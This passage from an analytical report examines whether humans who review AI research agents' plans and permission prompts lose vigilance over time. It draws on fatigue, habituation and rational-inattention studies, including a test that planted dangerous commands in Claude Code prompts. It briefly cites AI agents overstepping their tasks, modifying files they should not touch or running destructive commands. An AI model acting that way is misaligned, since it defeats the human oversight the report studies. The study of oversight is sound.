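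Thomson and colleagues tested this by giving people more opportunity for false alarms. Participants watched a stream of words and responded to any that named a four-legged animal. For one group, the stream also included animals without four legs, which were easier to mistake for targets than the everyday objects in the rest of the stream. Across all the words, sensitivity seemed to fall over time. When Thomson and colleagues compared only the four-legged animals with the other animals, sensitivity no longer fell, but the criterion still became stricter. They concluded that the loss of sensitivity had little basis in fact. Fraulini and colleagues objected to their theory and methods, and Klein and Feltmate agree that Thomson and colleagues left out large parts of the literature.

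More recent experiments vary the strength of the signal, which makes lapses easier to identify, because a person who isn't looking misses strong signals as well as weak ones. The first found a loss of sensitivity, a stricter criterion and more lapses. According to Hemmerich and colleagues, later ones have found only the stricter criterion and more lapses. Klein and Feltmate still think it unwarranted to rule out a loss of sensitivity in every kind of watch, and they doubt that a single theory will cover all the findings. So there is good evidence that people become more reluctant to report signals and that their attention lapses, but weaker evidence that they become less able to recognize signals.

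That would be fairly good news for direction reviews. If reviewers still see what is wrong with a plan but let it pass, a rule might help, such as having to write down the strongest objection before approving.

### Experts who set their own pace

Observers in a vigilance experiment cannot control when the signals appear. Experts who check mammograms for breast cancer do a similar search at their own pace, and researchers have studied them across more than a million real cases.

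In England two experts examine each woman's mammograms, usually in batches of a few dozen. If both go through a batch in the same order, any loss of vigilance affects both of them on the same women. *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings* (Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues, 2016) tested whether reversing the order for one reader would catch more cancers. The researchers randomized batches covering 1,194,147 women at 46 screening centers. The experts found cancer in 0.88% of women when they read in opposite orders and in 0.87% when they read in the same order. Earlier records had led the researchers to think that reversing the order might find one more cancer per 2,000 women, or 0.05 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.02 to 0.04 points, which excludes an increase that large.

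Reversing the order could help only if vigilance declined over a batch, and it seems it didn't. In an unplanned analysis, Taylor-Phillips and colleagues found that a reader was about as likely to detect a cancer in the 40th case of a batch as in the first. But 40 cases take only 20 to 30 minutes, so the batches may have been too short to show a decline.

Many readers went straight from one batch to the next, so their performance could be tested over longer periods. In *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) combined batches that an expert had read without a break of at least 20 minutes between them. To count cancers that readers had missed, they also included those found within three years of the screening. Over 200 cases, about two hours' work at the typical speed, the share of cancers that readers detected didn't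 change. Readers sped up from an average of 74 seconds per woman to 55. They also recalled fewer women for further tests, down from 4.7% to 3.2%, and nearly all of the reduction was in false alarms.

The readers caught as many cancers as before, even though they recalled fewer women and spent less time on each case, so a falling recall rate alone doesn't show that readers have stopped trying. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues explain this as a stricter criterion with unchanged sensitivity. At the start of a session, readers recalled women with minimal signs of cancer, most of whom were healthy, so they could become much stricter without missing many more cancers. If direction reviewers begin the day by objecting to nearly everything, fewer objections in the afternoon could be an improvement. But the reviewer in the table above starts with a higher threshold, and raising it from 1 to 1.3 loses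 about one in six hits.

A Norwegian study of 148 radiologists did find a small loss. Over the first 100 cases after a break, cancer detections fell by about 5% and false alarms by 19%. The Norwegian study's design was weaker, because radiologists may have put difficult cases aside for later. In the English data, the software recorded when readers changed the order, and the pattern in recalls held whether they worked through a batch forwards or backwards.

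Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest several reasons why mammography differs from watching a radar screen. The image stays in view, and readers can take as long as they need and choose their own breaks. Experts may also care more about finding a cancer than volunteers care about a clock hand. But controlling the pace may not prevent a decline under heavy pressure. In a study of 22 airport baggage screeners who controlled the timing of the images, there was a decline when the workload was high, but limited evidence of one at low and medium workloads.

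### Judges before lunch

Finding a tumor is still a search task, whereas decision fatigue, the idea that making many decisions lowers the quality of later ones, is about choices where people weigh several considerations. The usual prediction is that tired people choose whichever option takes the least effort.

The best-known evidence comes from Israeli parole boards. *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) covers 1,112 rulings by eight experienced judges over 50 days. The judges heard between 14 and 35 cases a day and spent about six minutes on each. A snack break and a lunch break divided the day into three sessions. At the start of each session, judges ruled in favor of about 65% of prisoners. The share fell almost to zero by the end of the session, then returned to about 65% after the break.

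Danziger and colleagues suggested that as the judges tired, they increasingly chose the easier option of leaving things as they were. Rejections did take less work, averaging 5.2 minutes compared with 7.4 for favorable rulings, and their written verdicts were about half as long. The number of cases a judge had already heard also predicted the rulings better than the time that had passed, as one would expect if deciding itself is tiring. But this is weak evidence, because the number of cases and the time passed are so closely related.

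The argument depends on the order of cases being unrelated to their merits. Danziger and colleagues believed that the order depended on when the prisoners' lawyers arrived, and that the lawyers didn't know about the effect of breaks. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011), in *Overlooked factors in the analysis of parole decisions*, interviewed three attorneys, a parole judge and five officials, and examined another 227 decisions. They found that the order wasn't random and that several factors contributed to the fall in approvals between breaks. If prisoners with weaker cases tend to come last in a session, approvals will fall even if the judge doesn't tire. Danziger and colleagues replied with new analyses and stood by their conclusion.

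The size of the effect is also in doubt. According to a footnote to National Geographic's *Justice is served, but more so after lunch*, sessions varied in length, so the points at the end of the graph are based on few cases, and on most days the share of favorable rulings didn't fall quite to zero. Maier, Powell and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Decision Fatigue in General Practitioners’ Prescribing Decisions*, recommend interpreting the study cautiously because critics argue that its results overestimate the effect.

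Maier and colleagues looked for smaller changes in a much larger set of decisions, from 262,456 visits to 2,909 Australian family doctors. They predicted that as the day went on, doctors would prescribe more of the drugs patients ask for and fewer of those patients need persuading to take. For every 15 additional patients, the odds of an antibiotic prescription rose by about 9%, while the odds for statins (drugs that lower cholesterol) fell by about a fifth and those for osteoporosis drugs by a quarter. All three changes also appeared in data from ten years earlier. The researchers had also expected more prescriptions for opioids and for benzodiazepines (a type of sedative), but opioid prescriptions showed no change, and benzodiazepine prescriptions fell slightly in the main data, though not in the earlier set.

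These results fit decision fatigue better than the parole figures do, because the changes are modest and the sample is large. But patients don't arrive in random order either. Someone with a sudden infection may take whatever appointment is left at the end of the day, while someone who needs a routine cholesterol check can book a morning visit. Maier and colleagues adjusted for patients' age, sex and whether they were new to the practice, which would remove only part of such a difference.

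### Nurses with the same callers

*No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare* (Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by comparing tired and fresh nurses who were taking calls from the same queue on Sweden's national medical advice line. The nurses judge how urgently each caller needs to see someone. The study was a registered report, meaning the journal accepted the plan before the researchers had access to the data. That matters in this field because almost any pattern can look like fatigue afterwards. Researchers have counted fewer operations, more antibiotics and more emergency referrals as signs of fatigue, each time because the option seemed easier or safer.

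Andersson and colleagues predicted that tired nurses would more often give the urgency rating they usually gave for a given type of complaint, and that their ratings would be higher on average. To test these predictions, the researchers used two sets of calls from a total of 231,076.

The morning and afternoon shifts overlapped between one and five on weekday afternoons. The morning nurses had worked for an average of 6.5 hours and taken about 26 calls, while the afternoon nurses had worked for about half an hour and taken four. Calls reached both groups in an essentially random order. This test used 9,648 calls for the urgency ratings and 6,158 for the usual-rating prediction. The other test compared calls just before and just after a break, when a nurse had taken at least five calls in quick succession on each side of it. It used 3,794 and 2,779 calls, respectively.

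The data supported neither prediction. In all four tests, the data were more than 22 times as likely if fatigue had no effect as if it had the predicted effect (a Bayes factor above 22). In the overlap between shifts, tired nurses rated calls 0.07 points higher on a scale from 0 to 4, with a 95% range from about zero to 0.15. Around breaks, the estimated effects were in the opposite direction from the one predicted.

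A less careful analysis of the same data would have supported decision fatigue. Nurses gave the highest urgency rating to 14.8% of callers at about 8 a.m. and 19.3% at about 6 p.m. Andersson and colleagues think the increase probably reflects different kinds of calls and clinic opening hours, because the difference nearly vanished when they compared nurses at the same time of day.

The Bayes factors overstate the case against a small effect. The analysis treated a shift of several points as plausible under the fatigue hypothesis, on a scale with only five levels, so a small real effect counts in favor of no effect. If the hypothesis had instead predicted shifts of around 0.2 points, the urgency ratings in the shift overlap would have favored fatigue by about two to one, which is hardly evidence either way. The two tests around breaks would still have favored no effect. So the study doesn't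 exclude a small effect, but it is good evidence against the large ones found in earlier work, such as at an orthopedic clinic where the share of patients scheduled for surgery fell from about 40% to 20% over half a day.

It also measured what nurses chose, without checking whether those choices were right. A nurse who began to mistake urgent cases for harmless ones as often as the reverse could keep the same average rating. The nurses also used software that guided them through each caller's symptoms, which may have prevented mistakes that people with a less structured task would make.

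*Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians* (Gutman, Eskenazi Anoshi and colleagues, 2026) found mixed patterns across two million visits to Israeli military clinics. Doctors granted sick leave in 12.4% of visits at 8 a.m. and 8.0% at 4 p.m. They sent 2.3% of patients to the emergency room at 8 a.m., 3.0% at noon, 2.4% just after lunch and 3.0% at 4 p.m. Neither antibiotic prescriptions for colds and similar infections nor X-rays for back pain showed a consistent trend, although Gutman and colleagues had expected a clear effect for antibiotics.

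Gutman and colleagues attribute the changes to decision fatigue, and the drop in emergency referrals after lunch does look like recovery. But they measured fatigue by time of day, which gave misleading results in the simpler analysis of the Swedish calls. Soldiers who wake up ill probably go to the clinic in the morning, and that alone could explain much of the decline in sick leave. The sample is many times larger than the Swedish one, but a larger sample can't correct for differences between morning and afternoon patients, so the nurse study remains the better test.

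### A day of direction reviews

Direction reviews are much slower than any of the work in these studies. The table compares the work in the studies with the two extreme review schedules for the person with six programs and 12 hours a week, assuming a five-day week.

| Work | Time per decision | Decisions in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Parasuraman's slower listening task | 4 seconds | 675 in a session |
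| Mammograms | 36 seconds (median) | up to 200 without a long break |
| Parole rulings | 6 minutes | 14 to 35 a day |
| Nurses' calls | 6.6 minutes (median) | about 21 a shift |
| Direction reviews, five per program a week | 24 minutes | 6 a day |
| Direction reviews, one per program a week | 2 hours | 1 or 2 a day |

The vigilance decrement probably has little bearing on someone who does one or two reviews a day. A research plan is still there after the reviewer looks away, and the reviewer can reread it, ask a question or take a break. The programs also differ from one another, which makes reviewing them less monotonous than even mammography, where the image stays in view too. *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)*, the protocol for the English trial, describes mammography work as highly skilled but "frequently intellectually nonchallenging".

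Parts of a review can still resemble keeping watch. A reviewer who scrolls through a long log for signs that correct answers leaked into the training data is looking for something rare among many similar entries. So is the person who reads the 50 or so agent transcripts that Anthropic's automated monitors pass on each week. Doing either task for an hour without a break could make the reviewer's judgement worse.

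The studies of judges, doctors and nurses are mainly relevant to the busier schedule. Six reviews of 24 minutes take 2.4 hours a day, close to the two and a quarter hours that the parole judges spent on their cases. If those judges did tire, a direction reviewer might too, and approval would be the easy option because a program usually continues unless someone objects. But the Swedish nurses showed little sign of a change over around 26 calls, and six reviews involve far fewer decisions. Approvals could plausibly rise slightly towards the end of the day, but a shift as sharp as the one in the parole graph is implausible.

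None of these studies covers the fatigue that may build up within a single long review. A nurse's call takes minutes, but someone who spends two hours reviewing a program decides at the end, after reading the charts and questioning the agents. The results for short decisions can't show whether that person would think of a better objection the next morning.

An organization could check whether its own reviews get worse over a run, but it would have the same problem as the parole study. A research lead who starts with the programs that seem to be in trouble will approve more plans in the afternoon, even if they aren't tired. To separate fatigue from the order of cases, the organization would have to assign programs to times of day at random. With 30 reviews a week, it would also need many months of data to detect a small effect.

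For the six programs, lack of time is a more serious problem than fatigue. On the busiest schedule, even a rested reviewer would have far too little time for each review, so spreading the reviews over more days or adding breaks would reduce fatigue but leave most of the risk of a wrong approval.

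## Do people stop reading when they are asked to approve often?

Approval fatigue is the decline in scrutiny when people are repeatedly asked for approval. A rested reviewer with plenty of time can still approve a plan without reading it because the last thirty were fine. This differs from the tiredness that researchers looked for in judges and nurses, which a break should relieve. Approval fatigue can build up over weeks and persist after a weekend off.

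One possible cause is habituation, a weaker response to a request or warning because someone has seen it many times. Researchers can tell habituation from tiredness by showing people something new, since tiredness weakens responses to everything and habituation only to what is familiar. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) used this method with 15 people, who lay in a brain scanner for about half an hour on each of five consecutive days. They saw repeated images of computer security warnings, mixed with new images of ordinary software. As the warnings repeated, activity fell in the parts of the brain that process images. People also looked at the warnings less closely. Their eyes settled on an average of 9.1 points per warning on the first day and 7.4 on the fifth.

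People may also check less because they have learned that the requests are nearly always fine, and that can be a reasoned choice. Both causes lead to more approvals and fewer objections, so they are hard to tell apart in most studies of approval fatigue.

### Permission prompts in Claude Code

The largest set of data on repeated approvals comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. In manual mode, it asks for the user's approval before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. A user may answer dozens or hundreds of these prompts in a day. Users were accepting 93% of prompts when Anthropic first described an automated alternative in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% by August 2026, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

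Since most commands deserve approval, Anthropic also tested whether people would notice a harmful one. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 testers who knew they were in a coding study but not what behavior it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including all but six of those the testers refused.

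If the testers recognized every dangerous command they read, they were reading about one prompt in seven. They may have read more and sometimes missed the danger, but these commands were meant to be obviously dangerous.

Testers refused about 17% of the planted dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts. But each tester saw only one planted command, so the two figures describe different people. Unless the command's timing was random, the late group may have contained more people who never read much, because people who click quickly get through more prompts. Some of the drop could also be the ordinary decline in performance over a working session.

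The more striking finding is that about five in six testers approved the dangerous command even early on. They may have brought a habit of clicking "approve" from their daily work, which would fit with approval fatigue building up over weeks. But they may also have been careless from the beginning because they were in a test environment, where a destructive command couldn't harm their own code or anything else they cared about. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing the prompts with its own automated check, so it had an interest in showing that people are bad at answering them. The result is good evidence that a permission prompt can fail badly as a safeguard, but 13.6% isn't a reliable estimate of how often programmers catch dangers to their own projects.

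A smaller experiment gave a very different rate. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), 34 participants approved or rejected an agent's actions one at a time. Of the 238 actions that went beyond what the agent should have done, they approved 96 and rejected the rest, about 60%. Each participant faced seven such actions instead of one, which may have kept them alert, and the actions were also different. How often people catch a bad request evidently depends heavily on how the requests are presented.

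Programmers' own accounts fit a partial decline in scrutiny. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked 107 software practitioners about permission requests. About 48% said they read the requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them, and 21% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and Salerno and colleagues think this is probably an underestimate. But 77% said they looked more carefully at requests to write or delete files or to gain higher privileges. One interviewee said skipping the prompts altogether was appealing because "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

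### Why users reject so many more plans

Claude Code can also present a plan for a task and ask the user to approve it. Users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of permission requests. This contrast is the most relevant finding in Anthropic's data for direction reviews, because users reviewing a plan judge whether the agent intends to do the right work. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists reviewing plans before execution as one alternative to approving each action. If people keep reading plans after they stop reading commands, the outlook for frequent direction reviews is fairly good.

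But rejecting a plan doesn't mean the same as rejecting a command. *Choose a permission mode*, in one version of the documentation, lists several ways to approve a finished plan and an option called "Keep planning", which returns the user's feedback to Claude for another round. Someone who wants to change a small part of a plan would naturally choose that option. Anthropic doesn't say whether it counts these requests for changes as rejections. If it does, the 39% includes many plans that users thought were nearly right. This would still be a good sign for a direction review, since users have to do some reading to suggest a change.

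Plans are probably also wrong more often than commands. Suppose users read both with equal care, catching 70% of those that need a change and objecting to 2% of the sound ones. If 1.5% of commands and about 54% of plans needed a change, users would reject 3% of commands and 39% of plans. A difference in the agent's error rates could therefore explain the whole difference in rejection rates, without any approval fatigue. The 54% could be realistic if it includes plans that merely leave something out. The planted commands suggest that people catch far fewer than 70% of bad commands, but the calculation shows that a rejection rate is weak evidence of how carefully people read.

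Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers why they step in while an agent is working. Their most common reasons concerned the direction of the work:

| Reason for stepping in | Share of developers |
|---|---|
| The agent misunderstood the task or went in the wrong direction | 65% |
| It chose a wrong or overcomplicated approach | 54% |
| It changed more than the developer had asked for | 51% |
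| It was about to modify files it shouldn't touch | 35% |
| It was about to run a risky or destructive command | 34% |

A user could often spot the first three faults in a plan. These are percentages of developers, so they don't measure how many plans were bad, but they fit the idea that people have more to object to in an agent's direction than in its individual commands.

A plan is also easier to judge than a command. A plan describes a goal and the steps towards it in ordinary language. A permission prompt may show only a line such as "python3 setup.py", an example from *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026). This looks routine, but approving it allows the whole script to run. The prompt doesn't show what the script does, so reading it more carefully wouldn't help much. Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspected diffs, which show the exact changes to a file, were less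 likely to approve four of the riskier kinds of action without close review. They suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check.

The people who see plans may also be unusual, because someone who asks for a plan has already decided to discuss the work before it starts. Wu and colleagues' respondents gave agents a high degree of autonomy in planning less often than in any other activity (34%, compared with 53% for testing). Many developers apparently want to do the planning themselves, and may read plans closely for that reason.

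Finally, plans are rarer than permission prompts. If a user sees 100 prompts and five plans in a day, they reject about three prompts and two plans. Perhaps people can make only a few objections a day, or perhaps they read plans because there are only five. The 39% rejection rate applies to plans at their present frequency, and doesn't show that people would keep rejecting bad ones if 50 arrived every day.

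To find out, Anthropic could compare how each user reviewed their first and hundredth plans, or look at users who suddenly have more plans to review. Even a steady rejection rate wouldn't show that people were still reading carefully, because they might keep asking for small changes while missing a basic mistake. Anthropic has planted bad commands and counted who caught them, but no one seems to have done the same with plans.

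### Reviewers who approve more AI-written code

Reviewing code requires more reading than clicking a prompt, which takes seconds. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) looked at whether people review AI-written code less carefully as they gain experience of it. They used public records of pull requests, which are proposed code changes that others can comment on, approve or send back. Their sample covered 11,429 reviews over about seven months of 2025, by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI agents.

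The reviewers approved 27.9% of pull requests in the earliest tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the latest tenth. The rise was smaller between the first and second halves of each person's reviews, from 30.1% to 36.8%, while formal requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Of the reviewers, 52% became more approving, 28% became less approving and 20% didn't change.

Reviewers also wrote fewer comments on specific lines of code, with the average falling 22%, from 1.01 per review in the first tenth to 0.79 in the last. The typical wait between a pull request being opened and reviewed grew from 3.9 hours to 13.5 hours, but most of that could be time in a queue. Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that reviewers became habituated as their workload grew, taking longer to get to each pull request and then examining it less.

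To check whether reviewers were becoming more lenient in general, Yu and colleagues collected reviews of human-written code from the same software projects. In January 2025, reviewers approved 30.7% of pull requests from agents and 37.8% of those from people. By June, the approval rate for people had fallen to 29.1%, while the rate for agents had risen to about ten percentage points above that. So reviewers hadn't become more lenient in general. They had changed how they treated AI-written code, or the code itself had changed.

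Both explanations remain possible. The agents in the sample received updates during 2025, and if their code got better, we would expect reviewers to approve more of it. Yu and colleagues point out that approval followed a person's experience with agents more closely than the calendar date, whereas better agents should have affected new and experienced reviewers alike. This argument is reasonable, but half the reviewers had 17 reviews or fewer, and reviewers gain experience as time passes, so the effects of experience and date are hard to separate. Experienced reviewers may also have received better code because they had learned to give agents clearer instructions or more suitable tasks.

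Yu and colleagues found that the reviewers whose approvals rose most also tended to cut their comments most. They take this as evidence against justified trust, arguing that people who had merely come to trust the agents would approve more but inspect as closely as before. But a comment usually records a problem or a question, so if the code has fewer faults, a reviewer who reads every line will write fewer comments and approve more often. The drop in comments would be easier to interpret if someone had counted the faults in the code, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct measure of code quality.

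Reviewers can also have good reason to trust agents more and still trust them too much. Suppose 20 of every 100 pull requests contain a serious fault and a reviewer catches 80% of them, so four faulty ones get through. The agents then improve until only ten in 100 have a serious fault. The reviewer notices the improvement, relaxes, and now catches half. Five faulty pull requests get through instead of four, although only two would have if the reviewer had stayed as careful as before.

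Experienced users of agents may also change how they supervise without supervising less. An Anthropic study of Claude Code, reported by The Decoder in early 2026, found that new users let the agent run without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when it went wrong. For users who do this, the drop in careful approvals is larger than the drop in oversight.

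A reviewer's trust is justified if it rises and falls with the quality of the work. If an agent got worse after an update, a reviewer with well-founded trust would notice and begin to object again, while a habituated one would keep approving. In software, the decline might show up within days as failed tests or user complaints. Someone reviewing research directions can stay too trusting for much longer, because wrong approvals come to light slowly.

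### Reminders in a doctor's office

In The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention*, Eric Brandwine, a security executive at Amazon, compares approving agents' actions to responding to alarms in an emergency room. Nurses respond to every alarm on their first day, but they become less careful after weeks of false alarms, and eventually someone misses a real emergency. This explanation is plausible, and medical records can be used to test it.

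*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) studied 112 primary-care clinicians in and around New York over three and a half years. When the clinicians opened a patient's record, the software often reminded them to do something, such as offer a vaccine or order a test. They received 1.27 million of these reminders, and a typical clinician accepted about one in five.

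For each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any one reminder. More than a quarter of the reminders had already come up for the same clinician and patient that year. Each five-percentage-point increase in the share of repeats was independently associated with 10% lower acceptance.

The first of these effects is large enough that showing more reminders can reduce the total number accepted. If each additional reminder lowers the acceptance rate by 30%, the expected number accepted per visit is proportional to n × 0.7ⁿ, where n is the number shown. This peaks at about three reminders and falls with a fourth or fifth. But the 30% comes from comparing different clinicians, not from showing the same clinician more reminders, so differences between their patients may explain some of it. Clinicians were also right to dismiss many of the reminders.

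Ancker and colleagues tested whether clinicians became used to a reminder over time, as in Brandwine's emergency room. They followed six new reminders from the month each one appeared. If clinicians had become used to them, acceptance should have started high and then declined. This happened with only one reminder, for flu vaccination, and patients seen late in the season had probably already had that vaccine elsewhere. The number of patients a clinician saw also made no difference. Ancker and colleagues concluded that the problem was too many uninformative reminders during complicated visits, which made the useful ones hard to pick out.

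Six reminders are too few to rule out habituation in medicine. Ancker and colleagues cite a trial in which doctors' responses to alerts about recruiting patients for research fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks. The clinicians who received the six reminders were already getting thousands of reminders a year, so they may have habituated to reminders in general before any of the six appeared.

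For direction reviews, the finding about repeats is more worrying. If a program has five reviews a week, each covers only about a day of work. On many days nothing important will have changed, so the reviewer will read much the same plan as the day before and again raise no objection. Shortening the interval therefore increases both the number of reviews and the share that contain nothing new, and the reviewer learns from those that there is little to find.

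Clinicians' first decisions also predicted their later ones. Clinicians who dismissed a reminder the first time dismissed later repeats for the same patient 88% of the time, compared with 52% for those who accepted it. Repeating a decision is often sensible, because the patient and the reasons are the same. Someone reviewing research direction who accepted a questionable assumption in March may also accept it in April and May, partly because they accepted it before.

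Timing also affects whether people read a request. *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, an interview study, describes clinicians quickly dismissing alerts that appeared when they had opened a patient's chart for another purpose. A research lead could just as quickly dismiss an approval request that interrupts other work, even if it is the only one that week.

### Warnings on a phone

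The clearest evidence of habituation over weeks comes from the second experiment by Vance and colleagues, which followed 102 students on their own phones. Each weekday for three weeks, the students had to download, try out and rank three apps from an online store that the researchers had built but pretended to have no connection with. Before each download, a notice listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers had told the students not to install any app that requested permission to charge purchases to their credit card, delete their photos, record audio at any time or sell their browsing data, and the students had passed a quiz on these rules.

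The students saw fewer than five notices a day on average, far fewer than a Claude Code user sees, and had no long sessions to tire them. Even so, the share of forbidden apps they rejected fell from 87% to 64% over the three weeks. In a survey at the end, they rated the permissions as very concerning, so they had not forgotten that the permissions were dangerous.

About half the students saw a notice that always looked the same, and their rate fell to 55%. The others saw notices that changed in color, layout or animation, and their rate fell only to 76%. In both groups, the permissions listed differed from app to app. So people can stop reading a familiar-looking form even when its contents change and they know the contents matter. A weekly research report with the same headings and charts in the same order could have this effect.

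Familiarity with the notices seems to have caused much of the drop in rejections. Nothing bad happened to students who installed a forbidden app, so they may have learned that the notices were false alarms, which would be closer to justified trust than to habituation. But students who saw changing notices had the same harmless experience and kept rejecting far more of the apps.

After a break of at least a day, attention partly came back. In the brain scanner, people's eyes settled on slightly more points when a warning reappeared the next morning than when they had last seen it the day before, but the increase didn't make up for the decline over the week. Under the model Vance and colleagues fitted to the phone data, a typical student who had seen 70 unchanging notices would reject a forbidden app about 55% of the time, or about 70% if the notice came after a break. The second figure is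 very uncertain, because the data are compatible with anything from almost no recovery to a nearly complete one.

### What recovery suggests about spacing reviews

If attention recovers between requests, leaving more time between direction reviews should help. How much it helps depends on whether a reviewer gets used to each program separately or to direction reviews as a whole. In the second case, a week between two reviews of one program gives the reviewer no rest if they spend it reviewing five other programs.

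A simple model shows the difference. Suppose that each review removes 3% of the attention a reviewer has left, which is close to the fall in the odds of rejecting a forbidden app with each unchanging notice. Suppose also that half of any lost attention returns in a week without reviews. If q is the share of the loss that remains when the next review arrives, attention eventually settles at

attention = (1 − q) / (1 − 0.97q)

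For a reviewer with six programs whose reviews are evenly spaced, this gives the following shares of their original attention:

| Reviews of each program | If each program feels different | If all reviews feel alike |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly | 97% | 80% |
| Twice a week | 93% | 66% |
| Five times a week | 83% | 44% |

A reviewer who finds the programs distinct is more attentive when reviewing each one five times a week than a reviewer who finds them all alike is when reviewing each one once a week. The one-week recovery time is a guess, since nobody has measured it for anything like a research review, and a slower recovery would lower every figure. A two-hour discussion of a plan takes much more thought than a notice on a phone, so each review may reduce attention by less than 3%. The figures are therefore more useful for comparing schedules than for predicting how much reviewers will miss.

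The model includes only direction reviews, but the same person may spend the rest of the day clicking through permission prompts. *Revisiting the Design Agenda for Privacy Notices and Security Warnings* (2023) warns that people who get used to ignoring security warnings in one setting may also ignore them in similar ones. If the same happened with permission prompts and direction reviews, a reviewer could arrive at a program's first direction review already in the habit of approving.

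The survey by Wu and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that the habit spreads so easily. Of the developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one kind of agent action without close review. Among the other developers the share was 67%, and the difference could be due to chance. Many people evidently approve prompts without reading them closely and still read code carefully, or at least believe they do. A direction review resembles a permission prompt even less than a code review does, unless the organization reduces it to a short summary with an "approve" button.

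## Why would a careful reviewer approve without looking?

A rested reviewer with no habit of clicking "approve" may still approve a plan without reading it, because examining it doesn't seem worth the effort. This is often sensible. It becomes more tempting as reviews become more frequent, because less can have gone wrong since the last review and waiting for the next one does less harm.

### Deciding how much to look

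The theory of rational inattention, which the economist Christopher Sims introduced in 2003, is about people who have plenty of information available but must spend mental effort to take it in. Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt (2021), in *Rational Inattention*, describe the standard model. A person first chooses what to find out and how precisely, then acts on what they have learned. They maximize

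expected payoff − k × expected reduction in uncertainty

where k is the price of attention. The model measures uncertainty by entropy, a quantity from information theory that is high when outcomes are hard to predict.

In this model, people pay more attention when the stakes are higher, when information takes less effort to get, and when they are less sure beforehand. Someone who expects one option to be best also leans towards it in every case, as if choosing it carried a fixed bonus, so a reviewer who expects sound plans would lean towards approving bad ones too. If the expectation is strong enough, or information takes enough effort to get, the person considers only one option and chooses it without learning anything first, which for a direction reviewer would be rubber-stamping.

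Reviewers have even more reason to skip a direction review than they would in the standard model. In the model, examining something takes less effort when there is little left to find out, but learning the context for a direction review takes the same effort whether or not anything has gone wrong.

People who use AI describe making this kind of trade-off. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, interviewed 12 regular users, who said they checked less when little was at stake, when they were in a hurry, or when the AI had done well before. One checked the AI's work at first and then stopped, saying, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Some users didn't realize they had stopped checking until something went wrong, such as when the AI cited an article that didn't exist. The theory explains deliberate lapses better than these unnoticed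 ones.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) treats skimming an agent's code as a choice that weighs the effort of checking against its benefits and can be rational "even for someone who intends to be careful". It cites research in which people engaged more with AI output when checking took less effort or the consequences of a mistake were more obvious. Most of this research predates agents that work alone for long periods.

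Andersson and colleagues based their predictions about tired nurses on rational inattention, assuming that processing information takes more effort when people are tired. Their null result suggests that tiredness didn't add much effort for those nurses, but it doesn't test whether rested people weigh effort against benefit.

### Who really makes the decision

A reviewer can have the right to stop a program without having much control over it. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In its model, a subordinate proposes a project and a superior can always overrule it. But a superior who knows little about the alternatives might choose something worse, so their best move is usually to approve, which gives the subordinate real authority without formal authority.

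Suppose the best project is worth B to the superior, who puts in enough effort to identify it with probability E. Otherwise they rely on the subordinate, who finds a project to propose with probability e. On average the superior gets a share α of B from the subordinate's favorite project, so α measures how well their interests match. The superior's expected payoff is

EB + (1 − E)eαB − cost of effort

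Being informed therefore raises the payoff from eαB to B, a gain of (1 − αe)B. If AI agents nearly always find a workable plan (e = 0.95) and their plans are worth 90% of the best one (α = 0.9), the gain is only 14.5% of B. If α were 0.5, the gain would be 52.5% of B. As agents get better at research and their plans get closer to what people want, a reviewer has less reason to examine those plans.

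In the model, the superior knows α. But part of a direction reviewer's job is to find out whether the agents' plans are as good as they seem. A reviewer who stops looking because α seems high also stops collecting the evidence that could show it has fallen.

Adding subordinates makes this worse, because each extra one makes it harder for the superior to learn about the others' projects. Aghion and Tirole write that an overloaded superior "involuntarily endorses many suboptimal projects". They also conclude that the best organization is always somewhat overloaded, because subordinates put more effort into finding projects when they don't expect to be overruled. That benefit applies to human researchers, but there is no obvious reason an AI agent would work harder because its reviewer is busy. When AI systems carry out most of a research program, overload probably still reduces the reviewer's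 control but brings less benefit in return.

Another version of the model deals with urgent decisions. Here the superior begins to examine a project only once the subordinate has proposed it, and the project waits in the meantime. It has a useful life of T, after which a better product replaces it. Let h be the rate at which the superior, on starting to look, would find out which project is best. Leaving out interest, the superior approves immediately if

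α / (1 − α) ≥ hT

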